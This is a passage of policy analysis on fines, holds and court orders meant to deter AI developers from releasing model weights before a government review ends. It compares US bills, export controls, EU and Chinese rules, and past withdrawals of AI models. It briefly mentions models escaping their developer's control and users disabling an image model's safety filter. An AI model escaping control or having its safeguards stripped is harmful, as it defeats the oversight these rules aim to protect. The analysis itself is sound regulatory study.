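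Price-fixing is also secret, and economists have estimated how likely it is to be detected. *Price Fixing: The Probability of Getting Caught* (1991), by Peter Bryant and E. Woodrow Eckard, uses the starting dates and lengths of conspiracies that US federal authorities prosecuted. It puts the chance of getting caught in any one year at no more than 13 to 17 per cent. This is an upper limit because the sample contains only conspiracies that the authorities eventually found. The estimate does not apply directly to gun-jumping, which usually lasts months rather than years and often takes place while officials are already examining both companies.

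*Stealth Consolidation* (2019), by the economist Thomas Wollmann, offers more direct evidence that companies respond to scrutiny. It examines mergers that became exempt from HSR reporting when Congress raised the threshold to $50 million in 2001. Investigations of these mergers fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors became more common among them, compared with mergers that companies still had to report. This suggests that companies consider the chance that officials will look at a deal. It offers little evidence of how the size of fines affects companies, because those that no longer had to report broke no waiting rule.

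The 2016 increase in the maximum HSR fine could provide a better test. If larger fines deter companies, buyers should have taken control early less often after the increase, especially in deals where a few weeks' head start was worth little more than the old fine. Researchers could check how often a random sample of merger contracts gave buyers control over ordinary business before clearance. They would need a measure like this, independent of enforcement, because larger fines also give officials more reason to bring cases, so prosecutions could rise while violations fell.

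## What penalties have been proposed or used against early AI releases?

Members of the US Congress have proposed fining AI developers $1 million to $10 million a day, roughly 19 to 190 times the maximum daily fine under the HSR Act. None of their bills has become law, and none would clearly create a waiting period. The fines would mostly apply to developers that do not join a testing programme, fail to report on their models or disobey an order against a model.

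Three bills set daily fines. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The third, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, has lapsed. All three cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold meant to single out the most powerful models. Anthropic has shown lawmakers its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The other rules in the table are already law.

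| Instrument | Trigger | Penalty | Enforcer | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Refusing to join a federal testing programme, or releasing a model without joining | At least $1 million a day | Not named | Bill, sent to committee in September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act: emergency orders | Violating an order against a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | US Attorney General | Bill, sent to committees in July 2026; under revision |
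| FRONTIER Act: transparency duties | Failing to publish or report required information | Up to $1 million per violation per day | US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general | Same bill |
| 2024 bill | Breaking any duty in the bill, including a ban on a particular model | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a banned model | Commerce Department and US Attorney General | Lapsed |
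| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, imminent risk of mass harm | Suspension of the model; no fine reported | Commerce Department, through a federal judge | Private draft |
| US export controls | Giving foreign nationals access without permission | Fines per violation; up to 20 years in prison if wilful | Commerce and Justice Departments | In force; used in June 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Breaking the duties for general-purpose models | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Enforceable since August 2026 |
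| China's generative AI rules | Offering a public service without the required filing | Warnings, suspension or removal of the service | Internet regulators | In force |

### A minimum fine with no maximum

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers would have to take part and supply whatever materials the department needed, which could include their code, training data and weights. A developer that did not comply could not release its model. The fine for a violation would be "not less than $1,000,000 per day".

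By contrast, the HSR Act sets only a maximum penalty, and the oil companies in the XCL case settled for well below theirs. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 94 days in violation would cost at least $94 million, and a judge could not reduce the amount. The government could probably still settle for less by alleging fewer days. If the developer in the running example released its model on day 10 without joining the programme and left it online until day 30, it would owe at least $20 million. Only the Constitution's ban on excessive fines would limit how much a court could add to that.

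The bill omits details that a court would need. It does not name an enforcer, explain how to set a fine above the minimum, or specify whether the fine is civil or criminal. The last omission matters because the government would need much stronger proof in a criminal case.

The bill also doesn't set a deadline for the tests or a standard that a model must meet. A developer that joined the programme on day 0 and answered every request could arguably release its model on day 10, before officials had finished testing it. It could even release a model that had done badly on the tests, because the programme would produce a report and recommendations rather than a pass or fail. The Energy Department might insist that "participating" means completing the tests, but the bill does not define the word.

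The bill's timing is also a problem. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, but the ban on release would apply as soon as the bill became law. For up to three months, developers would have to join a programme that did not yet exist. Congress could easily fix this by delaying the ban.

Senator Marsha Blackburn has since included the idea in a much broader draft, the Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine Intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act. One part has the same headings as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill: an obligation to participate, penalties and an evaluation programme for advanced AI.

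### A 90-day review with no ban on early release

The 2024 bill most resembled merger control. Before releasing a powerful model, a developer would have had to test it for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and send the results to a new office in the Commerce Department. The office could have opened a review, which it would have had to finish within 90 days of accepting the developer's notice. If it found that the developer had not done enough to reduce the risks, it could have prohibited the release.

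A developer could request another review, which could take a further 90 days, or appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who would also have 90 days to decide. The prohibition had no expiry date. The bill would have authorised $50 million for the office, five times the annual funding of the department's current testing centre.

However, the bill banned only the release of a model that the office had already prohibited, so it did not expressly forbid a release during the review. If the developer in the example had tested its model, given notice on day 0 and released the model on day 10, it would apparently have broken no rule. A prohibition on day 90 could then have forced the developer to withdraw hosted access, but if it had published the weights, anyone could have copied them in the preceding 80 days. The Commerce Department might have closed this gap by regulation, since the bill let it set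 timelines for testing and notice.

The penalties were strict by comparison. The office could have imposed fines of up to $1 million a day itself, while the US merger agencies must go to court to impose fines. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years, but the prison term would not have applied to a developer that released its model before the office reached a decision.

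### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has the largest fine of any of these bills, $10 million a day, but it would apply only to violations of an emergency order. The Commerce Secretary could issue a final order suspending or restricting a model only after finding that the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Without an order, a developer could release a model as soon as it was ready.

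The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only a few ways the model could contribute, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

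The word "imminent" may narrow this test less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the disaster itself may not have to be close at hand. A model that could already help someone build a weapon might qualify even if nobody was known to be planning an attack. A court could interpret the phrase more narrowly, and the first developer to receive an order would have good reason to argue for that.

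An order would normally come in two stages:

- **Provisional order.** The Secretary could issue one on a preliminary determination, before making a full finding. The developer would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too close. The order would last up to 45 days.
- **Final order.** This would require a written finding and the reasons for it. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding based on the latest facts.

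A developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing on the provisional order, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. Together, the two orders could keep a model off the market for 135 days before any renewal. Courts could review the provisional order during its first 45 days only on constitutional grounds.

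A provisional order could therefore work like a short hold on one model. But officials would first need some evidence that the model was dangerous, and they could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The purpose of an automatic hold is to give officials time to gather that evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials might get it from the independent evaluators that the largest developers would have to hire. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. Evaluators would report at least every six months, but developers would not have to wait for a report before releasing a model.

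If the Secretary served an order on day 5, and the developer released the model anyway on day 10 and kept it online until day 30, the fine could reach $200 million for a single continuing violation. Anyone who wilfully violated the order, or directed someone else to, could also face a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation and 10 years in prison. The threat of prison would give executives a reason to obey even if the company could easily afford the fine.

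### Smaller fines for missing paperwork

The FRONTIER Act's other daily fines would penalize developers more for withholding information than for releasing a model quickly. A developer would have to publish a report on each new model, including any assessment of catastrophic risks, "before, or concurrently with" its release, so it could comply by publishing both at the same time. If it released the model without a report, it could owe up to $1 million for each day the report was missing.

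Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would also have to register with the Commerce Department. An unregistered developer would owe $10,000 for each day it developed, released or operated a covered model, or $200,000 for 20 days.

State attorneys general could sue over missing reports and registrations if they had signed up to receive information under the bill. Only the US Attorney General could sue to enforce an emergency order. A state that thought the federal government was too lenient could therefore sue a developer over missing paperwork, but not for releasing a model in breach of an emergency order.

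The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as transparency and independent audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the bill targets. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither the California nor the New York law makes developers wait for a government review.

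Trahan is now rewriting this part. On 19 November she released an outline that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was still unpublished on 29 November, so this section describes the fines in the July version.

### Anthropic's draft and the Senate talks

According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model under Anthropic's draft, and it would have to convince a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending the model.

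The threshold, which resembles the FRONTIER Act's, is more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. But the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as some crimes that a model might commit without human oversight.

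The bigger difference is who would have to wait during a dispute. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to obey the Secretary's order as soon as it received it, even while contesting it. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could stay available until the judge ruled. The US merger agencies also need a judge to block a deal, but the HSR waiting period gives them time to prepare. Anthropic's draft appears to have no such period, so a court order could come too late if the model's weights had already been published.

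An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the company's draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". CNA reported that Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, since the law would apply to it and the government had suspended two of its models four months earlier. The draft would still go further than current US law.

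Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators have also discussed a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A duty of care would leave more room for argument than a hold, because the two sides could spend years disputing whether the developer had been careful enough.

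Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several proposals from members of Congress that would go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees of AI companies who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. Representative Ted Lieu's planned AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems. It would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown only after a system had caused certain kinds of catastrophe.

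### The bills' chances in the next Congress

The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the House sent it to two committees on 23 July. Like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

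Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. Trahan may go ahead with her revised bill without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who had not agreed to her changes, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The revised bill would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help to build their successors.

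The president could still veto a bill. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that might hold back the industry. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators, so they would need at least 11 Republicans to reach the 67 votes required to override a veto if every senator votes. A law with daily fines is possible in 2027, but it probably needs either Trump's consent or an incident serious enough to split his party.

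### How export controls suspended two models

In June 2026, the government used export controls to interrupt access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without needing any of these bills. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries, but sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export even when both parties are in the United States. A restriction on exports could therefore affect domestic users of a service.

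Anthropic said it halted access on 12 June because of the restrictions and that access returned on 1 July, after the government lifted them on 30 June, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the Commerce Department's export controls, sets a maximum civil fine of $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. A wilful violation carries a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The department can also take away a company's right to export. The Act has no daily fine, but if each transfer to a foreign user counted as a separate violation, the total for a popular chatbot could grow very quickly.

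Export controls worked quickly here because Anthropic hosted the models and chose to comply. They would be much less useful against an open-weight release, since the export rules generally exclude software that anyone can freely obtain. They also restrict who may use a model rather than give the government time to examine it, so a developer that could keep foreign users out could release a model to Americans on day 10 of a review without exporting anything.

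The FRONTIER Act would limit this use of export controls. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders. Developers could challenge any other restriction imposed on that ground. But the government could still use export controls for a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign military. A court might then have to decide which reason really motivated the officials.

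### The European Union's powers after release

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. If a company breaks these rules intentionally or negligently, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with annual sales of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, less than a third of the maximum for gun-jumping. The €15 million alternative, which EU merger fines lack, matters for companies with sales below €500 million, because 3 per cent of their sales is less than €15 million.

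The Commission can also require a company to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Ignoring such a demand can itself lead to a fine. None of these powers could retrieve weights that people had already copied.

The Act does not require developers to wait before releasing a model. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the US bills. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will, which can be well before release. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks, but it does not need the Commission's approval to release the model.

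If the developer in the example released its model to Europeans on day 10 of a Commission investigation, the timing alone would not break the Act. The Commission would have to show that the developer had failed in another duty, such as testing the model properly, whereas closing a deal early is enough to prove a gun-jumping violation.

### China's filing requirement

China comes closer to requiring permission before launch. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator if it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, regulators expect the company to do both before launch. The rules do not cover a company that uses a model only internally.

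This is a conditional ban rather than a waiting period. The duty applies to public services, so it is less clear how it would apply to a developer that published a model's weights and left others to build services with them.

Regulators can warn a company, order it to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspend its service. Other laws, such as those on cybersecurity, allow fines. The measures set no daily fine, but suspension may matter more than a fine to a company that needs Chinese customers.

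The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, has taken action against unfiled services. In June 2025 it announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 products, including apps and chatbots. The campaign also targeted tools for making fake nude images, and the announcement did not give a separate total for unfiled services.

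## Can a fine deter a release that cannot be undone?

A fine can deter a developer from publishing a model's weights during a hold, but it has to work before the developer publishes. Afterwards the developer can take down its download page but can't retrieve the copies, so a fine that grows each day gives it little reason to do more than take the page down. Courts would also probably stop counting days once the developer stopped offering the download, so even at $10 million a day, a developer that did so the next day might owe only $10 million or $20 million.

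### Why copies survive a withdrawal

Weights are ordinary computer files that work without any connection to the developer, so the developer cannot switch them off. Taking down the original page stops downloads there, but anyone who already has a copy can upload it elsewhere.

A government could ask the large hosting sites to remove these uploads. Sites can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. But changing a single number in the file produces a different fingerprint, and people often change weights for ordinary reasons, such as training a model further on their own data or storing its numbers less precisely so that it fits on a cheaper machine.

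To undo the release, the developer would have to get every copy deleted, because the model can spread again from a single one. Suppose 100 people download the model in the first few hours, and each has a 95 per cent chance of deleting it when asked. The chance that all 100 delete it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

### Microsoft withdraws WizardLM-2

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia published the weights of the language model WizardLM-2. Microsoft deleted it within hours. The team explained in a post on 16 April, quoted by Android Authority, that it had "accidentally missed an item required in the model release process". The item was toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces abusive or otherwise harmful text.

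By then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft declined to comment on the article.

The hosting company OctoAI had also moved quickly. Its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* says that Microsoft withdrew the weights almost as fast as OctoAI could launch the model for its customers. OctoAI kept offering the model as an experimental service called "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". It chose a general name because it planned to keep changing the model behind the service, but anyone searching for "WizardLM-2" could have missed it.

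Microsoft already had something like a private hold. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) summarises a news report in which an employee said the company's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every AI model before publication. The rule applied to Microsoft's own staff, yet the model was still released. A fine can deter such a mistake only indirectly, by giving a company a reason to spend more on prevention, for example by having a second person approve each upload.

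### Runway publishes Stable Diffusion 1.5

In October 2022 Runway, which makes AI tools for images and video, published the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway had created this version, but another company, Stability AI, had paid for the computing power to train it, according to IEEE Spectrum.

Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove the model, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. A Hugging Face employee recorded the request in a public thread, julien-c's *Report : Legal issue(s)*. Runway's chief executive replied there that the release had not breached anyone's rights, and he thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation". Stability AI then withdrew its request.

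Hugging Face had put a warning on the model during the dispute but had not removed it. One user wrote in the thread that they were typing the download command as they read. People could likewise download a model released in breach of a hold if officials needed even a day to persuade a website to act.

Runway later took down the page itself, around August 2024, according to *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*, a notice from the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai. Other users had kept copies. ZXC172's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* describes one copy as an archival re-upload of the page Runway had removed. Another copy, flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, was still online in August 2026, nearly four years after the original release.

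People may discover a model's faults long after its release. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found hundreds of items of child sexual abuse material in a major data set used to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway took down its page for the model, but its reason is unclear, and it did not answer IEEE Spectrum's request for comment. Runway could stop the model's distribution only from its own page.

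Neither company was under a government hold, and neither case shows how many copies people made. But WizardLM-2 was available for only a few hours, so even a fast withdrawal may come too late.

### When would the violation end?

Suppose a law set a 30-day hold and borrowed the fine in the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the US Congress: up to $10 million for each day that a violation continues. The developer publishes its weights on day 10 and takes down its page on day 11. The maximum fine depends on what exactly the law treats as the violation:

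| What counts as the violation | Last day counted | Maximum fine | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act of publishing | Day 10 | $10 million | No, it is already over |
| Offering the weights for download | Day 11 | $20 million | Yes, by taking down the page |
| The model being public before the hold expires | Day 29 | $200 million | No |
| Copies remaining in circulation | None | No limit, at $3.65 billion a year | No |

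Part of a day counts as a full day in the $20 million figure because the government counted both the first and last days in the XCL case. Offering the weights would also cost the developer $200 million if it left its page up for the rest of the hold.

The FRONTIER Act's wording best supports counting the days the developer offers the download. The bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for purposes that include "use, modification, copying". A developer does this while its download page is up, but after that, other people are making the model available.

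Under the bill, an emergency order would also bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who knew about the order and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer. It would normally cover modified versions of the model too. But it would probably not bind a stranger who uploads a copy without any contact with the developer. It would be odd to fine the developer every day for something the stranger could lawfully do.

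The U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning about daily fines in *United States v. ITT Continental Baking Co* (1975) supports the same conclusion. A large baker had agreed not to acquire other bakeries for ten years and then acquired some anyway. The law allowed a fine of up to $5,000 per violation and counted each day of a "continuing failure or neglect to obey" separately. The trial judge found two prohibited purchases, treated each as a single completed violation, and fined the company $5,000 for each. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It held that "acquiring" a bakery included keeping it, so the violation lasted until the company gave the bakery up.

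The majority also explained which violations suit a daily fine. Examples given to Congress included price-fixing conspiracies and a billboard left standing in defiance of an order against false advertising. In these cases, the harm and the offender's advantage grow over time, and the offender could end the effects. Without these features, the majority wrote, daily fines would probably deter no better than a single fine, and it would be "unfair" to let them accumulate.

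A developer can take down a download page, like the billboard, but doing so does not destroy the copies people have already downloaded. Those copies may do more harm as they spread.

The government could find some support in the same decision. The majority wanted to prevent companies from treating the fine as a "minor tax" on a profitable violation, and a $10 million fine for an irreversible release might be just that. The majority also said that daily fines were meant for harm that an offender could end or *minimise*. A developer can reduce the harm a little by asking hosting sites to delete copies, so a court might count the days the developer failed to try.

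Congress could also choose a different rule for AI by stating it clearly, because the decision interpreted older laws and a negotiated order. Four of the nine judges would have limited even the baker's violation to the act of buying, so the verb in a new law could change the fine by hundreds of millions of dollars.

The FRONTIER Act would send enforcement cases to the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., and appeals would go to the federal appeals court there. That appeals court has considered continuing violations in a dispute about the deadline for suing. Vernon Earle, a Jamaican prisoner, argued that the city had a duty to tell him of his right to contact his consulate, and had breached it every day since his arrest in 1985. The court held that he had sued too late.

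Judge Karen Henderson (2012) wrote in *Earle v. District of Columbia* that a violation can continue if the text of a law imposes a continuing duty to act or to refrain from acting. Drawing on earlier decisions, she distinguished this from the "lingering effect of an unlawful act" and the "mere failure to right a wrong". The case concerned the deadline for suing, not the number of days for which someone can be fined, but copies that still circulate after the developer takes down its page look very much like a lingering effect.

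The $200 million fine would therefore need firmer wording than "no developer may release a model before day 30". Congress could say that the violation lasts until the hold expires, even if the developer withdraws the model. Judges would then have little room to stop counting days of violation on day 11.

### A fine that grows without end

An endless fine would be harder to defend. Even the FRONTIER Act would set some limit, because its emergency orders lapse. Suppose the Commerce Secretary served a provisional order on day 5 and replaced it on day 50 with a final order that lasted 90 days. If the violation ran from the release on day 10 until the final order lapsed on day 140, the maximum fine would be $1.3 billion. The Secretary could renew the order, however, and copies still in circulation might help justify that.

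Officials could also make an endless fine larger by waiting to sue. The trial judge in the bakery case thought it would be unreasonable for them to knowingly let daily fines build up without giving early notice, although his remark did not decide any issue. A developer that can't recall its weights would have a stronger complaint, because it could not have ended the violation even with an earlier warning.

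Fining the developer for every day from release until the hold expires makes more sense. The developer can't reduce this fine after publishing, but it can reduce it by publishing later. A release on day 10 costs up to $200 million and a release on day 29 costs up to $10 million, so the developer pays for each day of review the government loses.

That fine can fail to match the harm, though. If officials were about to order the developer to withhold the model, a release on day 29 would do nearly as much damage as one on day 10, but the fine would be a twentieth as large. A large fixed fine for publishing the model early would avoid this problem, and courts would not have to decide when the violation ended.

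### Could the developer join the programme afterwards?

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, also before the US Congress, forbids anyone to deploy an advanced AI system "unless that person is in compliance" with its duties to join the testing programme and supply materials. A developer might therefore be able to end its violation by meeting those duties after release, without withdrawing or changing the model.

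Suppose a developer publishes its model's weights on day 10 without joining the programme. On day 15 it joins and hands over everything the Energy Department has asked for. It now complies, so the bill apparently no longer forbids it to deploy the model. It would owe at least $5 million for the five days from day 10 to day 14, and it could leave its download page up.

The bill also defines deployment as "an action taken" to release a system or otherwise provide access to it. If that action is the upload, the unlawful release ended on day 10, and the minimum fine for it is $1 million. Joining on day 15 would then end only the separate violation of not taking part. The words "provide access" suggest that the release violation lasts as long as the page is up. Under either interpretation, the developer could end the violation while other people still had the weights.

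This may suit the bill's purpose, which is to collect information for Congress. A developer that can stop the fine by joining has a good reason to join. Officials can still learn useful things from testing a public model, such as which computer systems need better protection, but other people could already be using the model by then.

A developer that refuses to join would also be in violation before it released anything, because the duty to take part covers developers that have begun training an advanced system. The bill does not specify whether an unlawful release would add a second fine of at least $1 million a day. If it would not, the minimum fine would give such a developer no extra reason to keep its weights private.

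### What $10 million means to a large developer

Officials would notice an open publication almost at once, so a developer could not hide it. The FRONTIER Act would also make it harder to escape a fine the way Illumina did. If the government sued a developer for violating a final order, the developer could challenge the order's validity only in a separate case.

But the largest developers could afford to pay. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a source cited by Reuters. Axios reported in late September, also from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Neither figure is certain. At $65 billion, a company takes in about $178 million a day, so:

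- **$10 million** is about 5.6 per cent of one day's revenue, or what the company takes in every 80 minutes. At $70 billion a year, it is about 5.2 per cent.
- **$200 million** is about 27 hours of revenue.
- **$1.6 million**, the maximum for 30 days of gun-jumping under the HSR Act, is about 13 minutes of revenue.

A company compares the fine with what it gains by releasing early, not with its total revenue. For a hosted model, a fine of $10 million a day exceeds the extra revenue unless the new model raises the company's sales by more than 5.6 per cent. The cost of running the model also reduces the gain. A daily fine of this size could therefore deter many early hosted launches. At the HSR rate, a sales increase of 0.03 per cent would cover the fine.

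An open-weight release brings in no subscription revenue by itself. The developer may hope that programmers will build on its model instead of a competitor's, or it may want to spoil a competitor's launch. These benefits are hard to value, and they can last long after the developer takes down the model's download page. If a developer expects them to be worth $50 million, a $20 million fine won't deter it, even if the developer is certain to pay. A $200 million fine will deter it if it thinks the chance of paying is above one in four.

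### Publishers who cannot pay

Some publishers could not pay even the smaller fine. In 1986 Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. People who cause more harm than they can pay for have too little reason to be careful, because they can't lose more than they own. A $200 million fine would deter a start-up with $5 million in assets no more than a $10 million fine would.

A rich company could try to exploit this by publishing a model through a subsidiary with few assets. The FRONTIER Act would make that harder because its orders would bind a developer's affiliates and successors. The bill's prison terms could also deter executives at a company with nothing left to lose.

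Fines are harder to collect from foreign publishers. A US court can fine a foreign company, but officials usually need to find assets in the United States to collect the money, because courts in other countries generally refuse to enforce foreign penalties. A company with American customers or bank accounts has business or money to lose. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, and some of these companies may have little that a US court could seize.

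If the publisher is anonymous, officials may not know whom to sue. Few anonymous publishers could train a model large enough for the US bills to cover, because that takes vast computing power. But an anonymous publisher could release a leaked copy of someone else's model.

### How much risk does one more open model add?

Large fines would be hard to justify if an early release added little danger. Supporters of open models often focus on *marginal risk*, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with other models and public information. WizardLM-2 may have added little risk because it was a further-trained version of Mixtral-8x22B, whose weights were already public and would have remained so even if every copy of WizardLM-2 had been deleted.

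A user in the Hugging Face thread made a similar argument about Stable Diffusion 1.5, writing that the "genie was already out of the bottle" when version 1.4 came out. People had quickly learned to turn off the earlier version's filter for sexual images. The user argued that holding back the new version would mostly discourage people from upgrading.

This argument is weaker for a model that can do something no public model can, and a hold would mainly concern such models. A developer can also monitor the use of a hosted model and block dangerous requests, whereas people who have the weights can remove such protections. And if each new model only slightly exceeds the last public one, every release may look safe even though the total increase in risk is large.

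The FRONTIER Act partly reflects the marginal-risk argument. Information from a model would not count towards a catastrophic risk if people could find substantially the same information elsewhere, but a developer could not use this exemption merely because another general-purpose AI model already provided it. The developer might still argue that the help its model gave to weapon makers was already "publicly available", because the bill uses that phrase separately in its definition of catastrophic risk.

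The harm from a breach also depends on what the review would have found. If officials would have allowed the release on day 30, the public gets the model 20 days sooner, but if they would have blocked it, the public has a model it should never have had.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the review would have led officials to block the model permanently, and that releasing such a model would cause $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, ten times the $10 million fine for a single act of publishing. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected harm is $1 million and the fine looks excessive. Nobody knows the numbers before the review, so people who expect reviews to find serious dangers will want larger fines than those who don't.

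### The cost of very large fines

Very large fines could suppress useful releases. Researchers can study the inner workings of an open model, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. The developer receives only a small part of these benefits, so even a modest legal risk may persuade it to keep the weights private. For example, a developer that sees a 5 per cent chance of a $200 million fine faces an expected cost of $10 million.

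A short hold limits this problem, because a developer willing to wait 30 days can publish its model without paying a fine. The fine would mostly discourage developers that weren't sure whether the hold covered their model or when it had ended. Clear rules would help them more than a smaller fine would. A judge could also reduce the fine for an honest mistake, unless the law set a minimum, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would.

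Some companies might not need the threat of a large fine, because they care about their reputation and will need officials' goodwill when their next model is ready. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 within hours, apparently without any threat of a fine, and its researchers apologised publicly. Stability AI later stressed to IEEE Spectrum that it had not released or maintained Stable Diffusion 1.5.

These examples are encouraging but a weak test. Microsoft's researchers had made a mistake, and the company had little to gain by leaving the model online. A developer that deliberately published its weights to get ahead of a competitor would already have decided that the benefits were worth some damage to its reputation.

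### When is a fine enough?

A fine will probably deter a developer that has money within the court's reach, knows that the hold covers its model, and expects to pay more than it can gain. The law can help by making the full amount due when the developer publishes the weights, so that taking them down an hour later doesn't reduce the fine. It could also base the fine on the company's size. At the EU's maximum for gun-jumping, 10 per cent of annual turnover, a company with a turnover of $65 billion would risk a fine of $6.5 billion.

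No fine will deter a publisher that has no money, stays anonymous or keeps its assets abroad. A larger fine can make accidents less common, but it can't prevent all of them.

Even a fine that deters almost everyone may not protect the public well enough. Merger control can tolerate an occasional breach, because each one affects a limited market and officials can often separate the companies again. Suppose that 20 AI developers a year must each hold back a model's weights, and that the fine gives each of them a 98 per cent chance of complying. The chance that all 20 comply is about 67 per cent. In about one year out of three, at least one model would become permanently public before its review ended.

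## What could stop a breach before it happens?

A court could block a planned release if officials heard about it in time. They might not, because a developer can publish a model's weights within minutes of deciding to. Controls on who can copy the weights work faster and can also prevent accidental releases, but they depend on the developer's cooperation. Other measures, such as personal liability and bonds, only deter a breach by making it more costly.

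### Court orders against a planned release

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the Attorney General sue before anyone had broken an emergency order. If the government showed that a person "has violated, or is about to violate" the order, the judge would have to issue an injunction or another order requiring compliance.

US judges normally have more discretion. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that they will probably win the case, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour them. The bill would spare the government from proving irreparable harm or showing that a fine would not be enough. Without this exemption, the two sides could spend weeks arguing over how much damage a public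 model would do.

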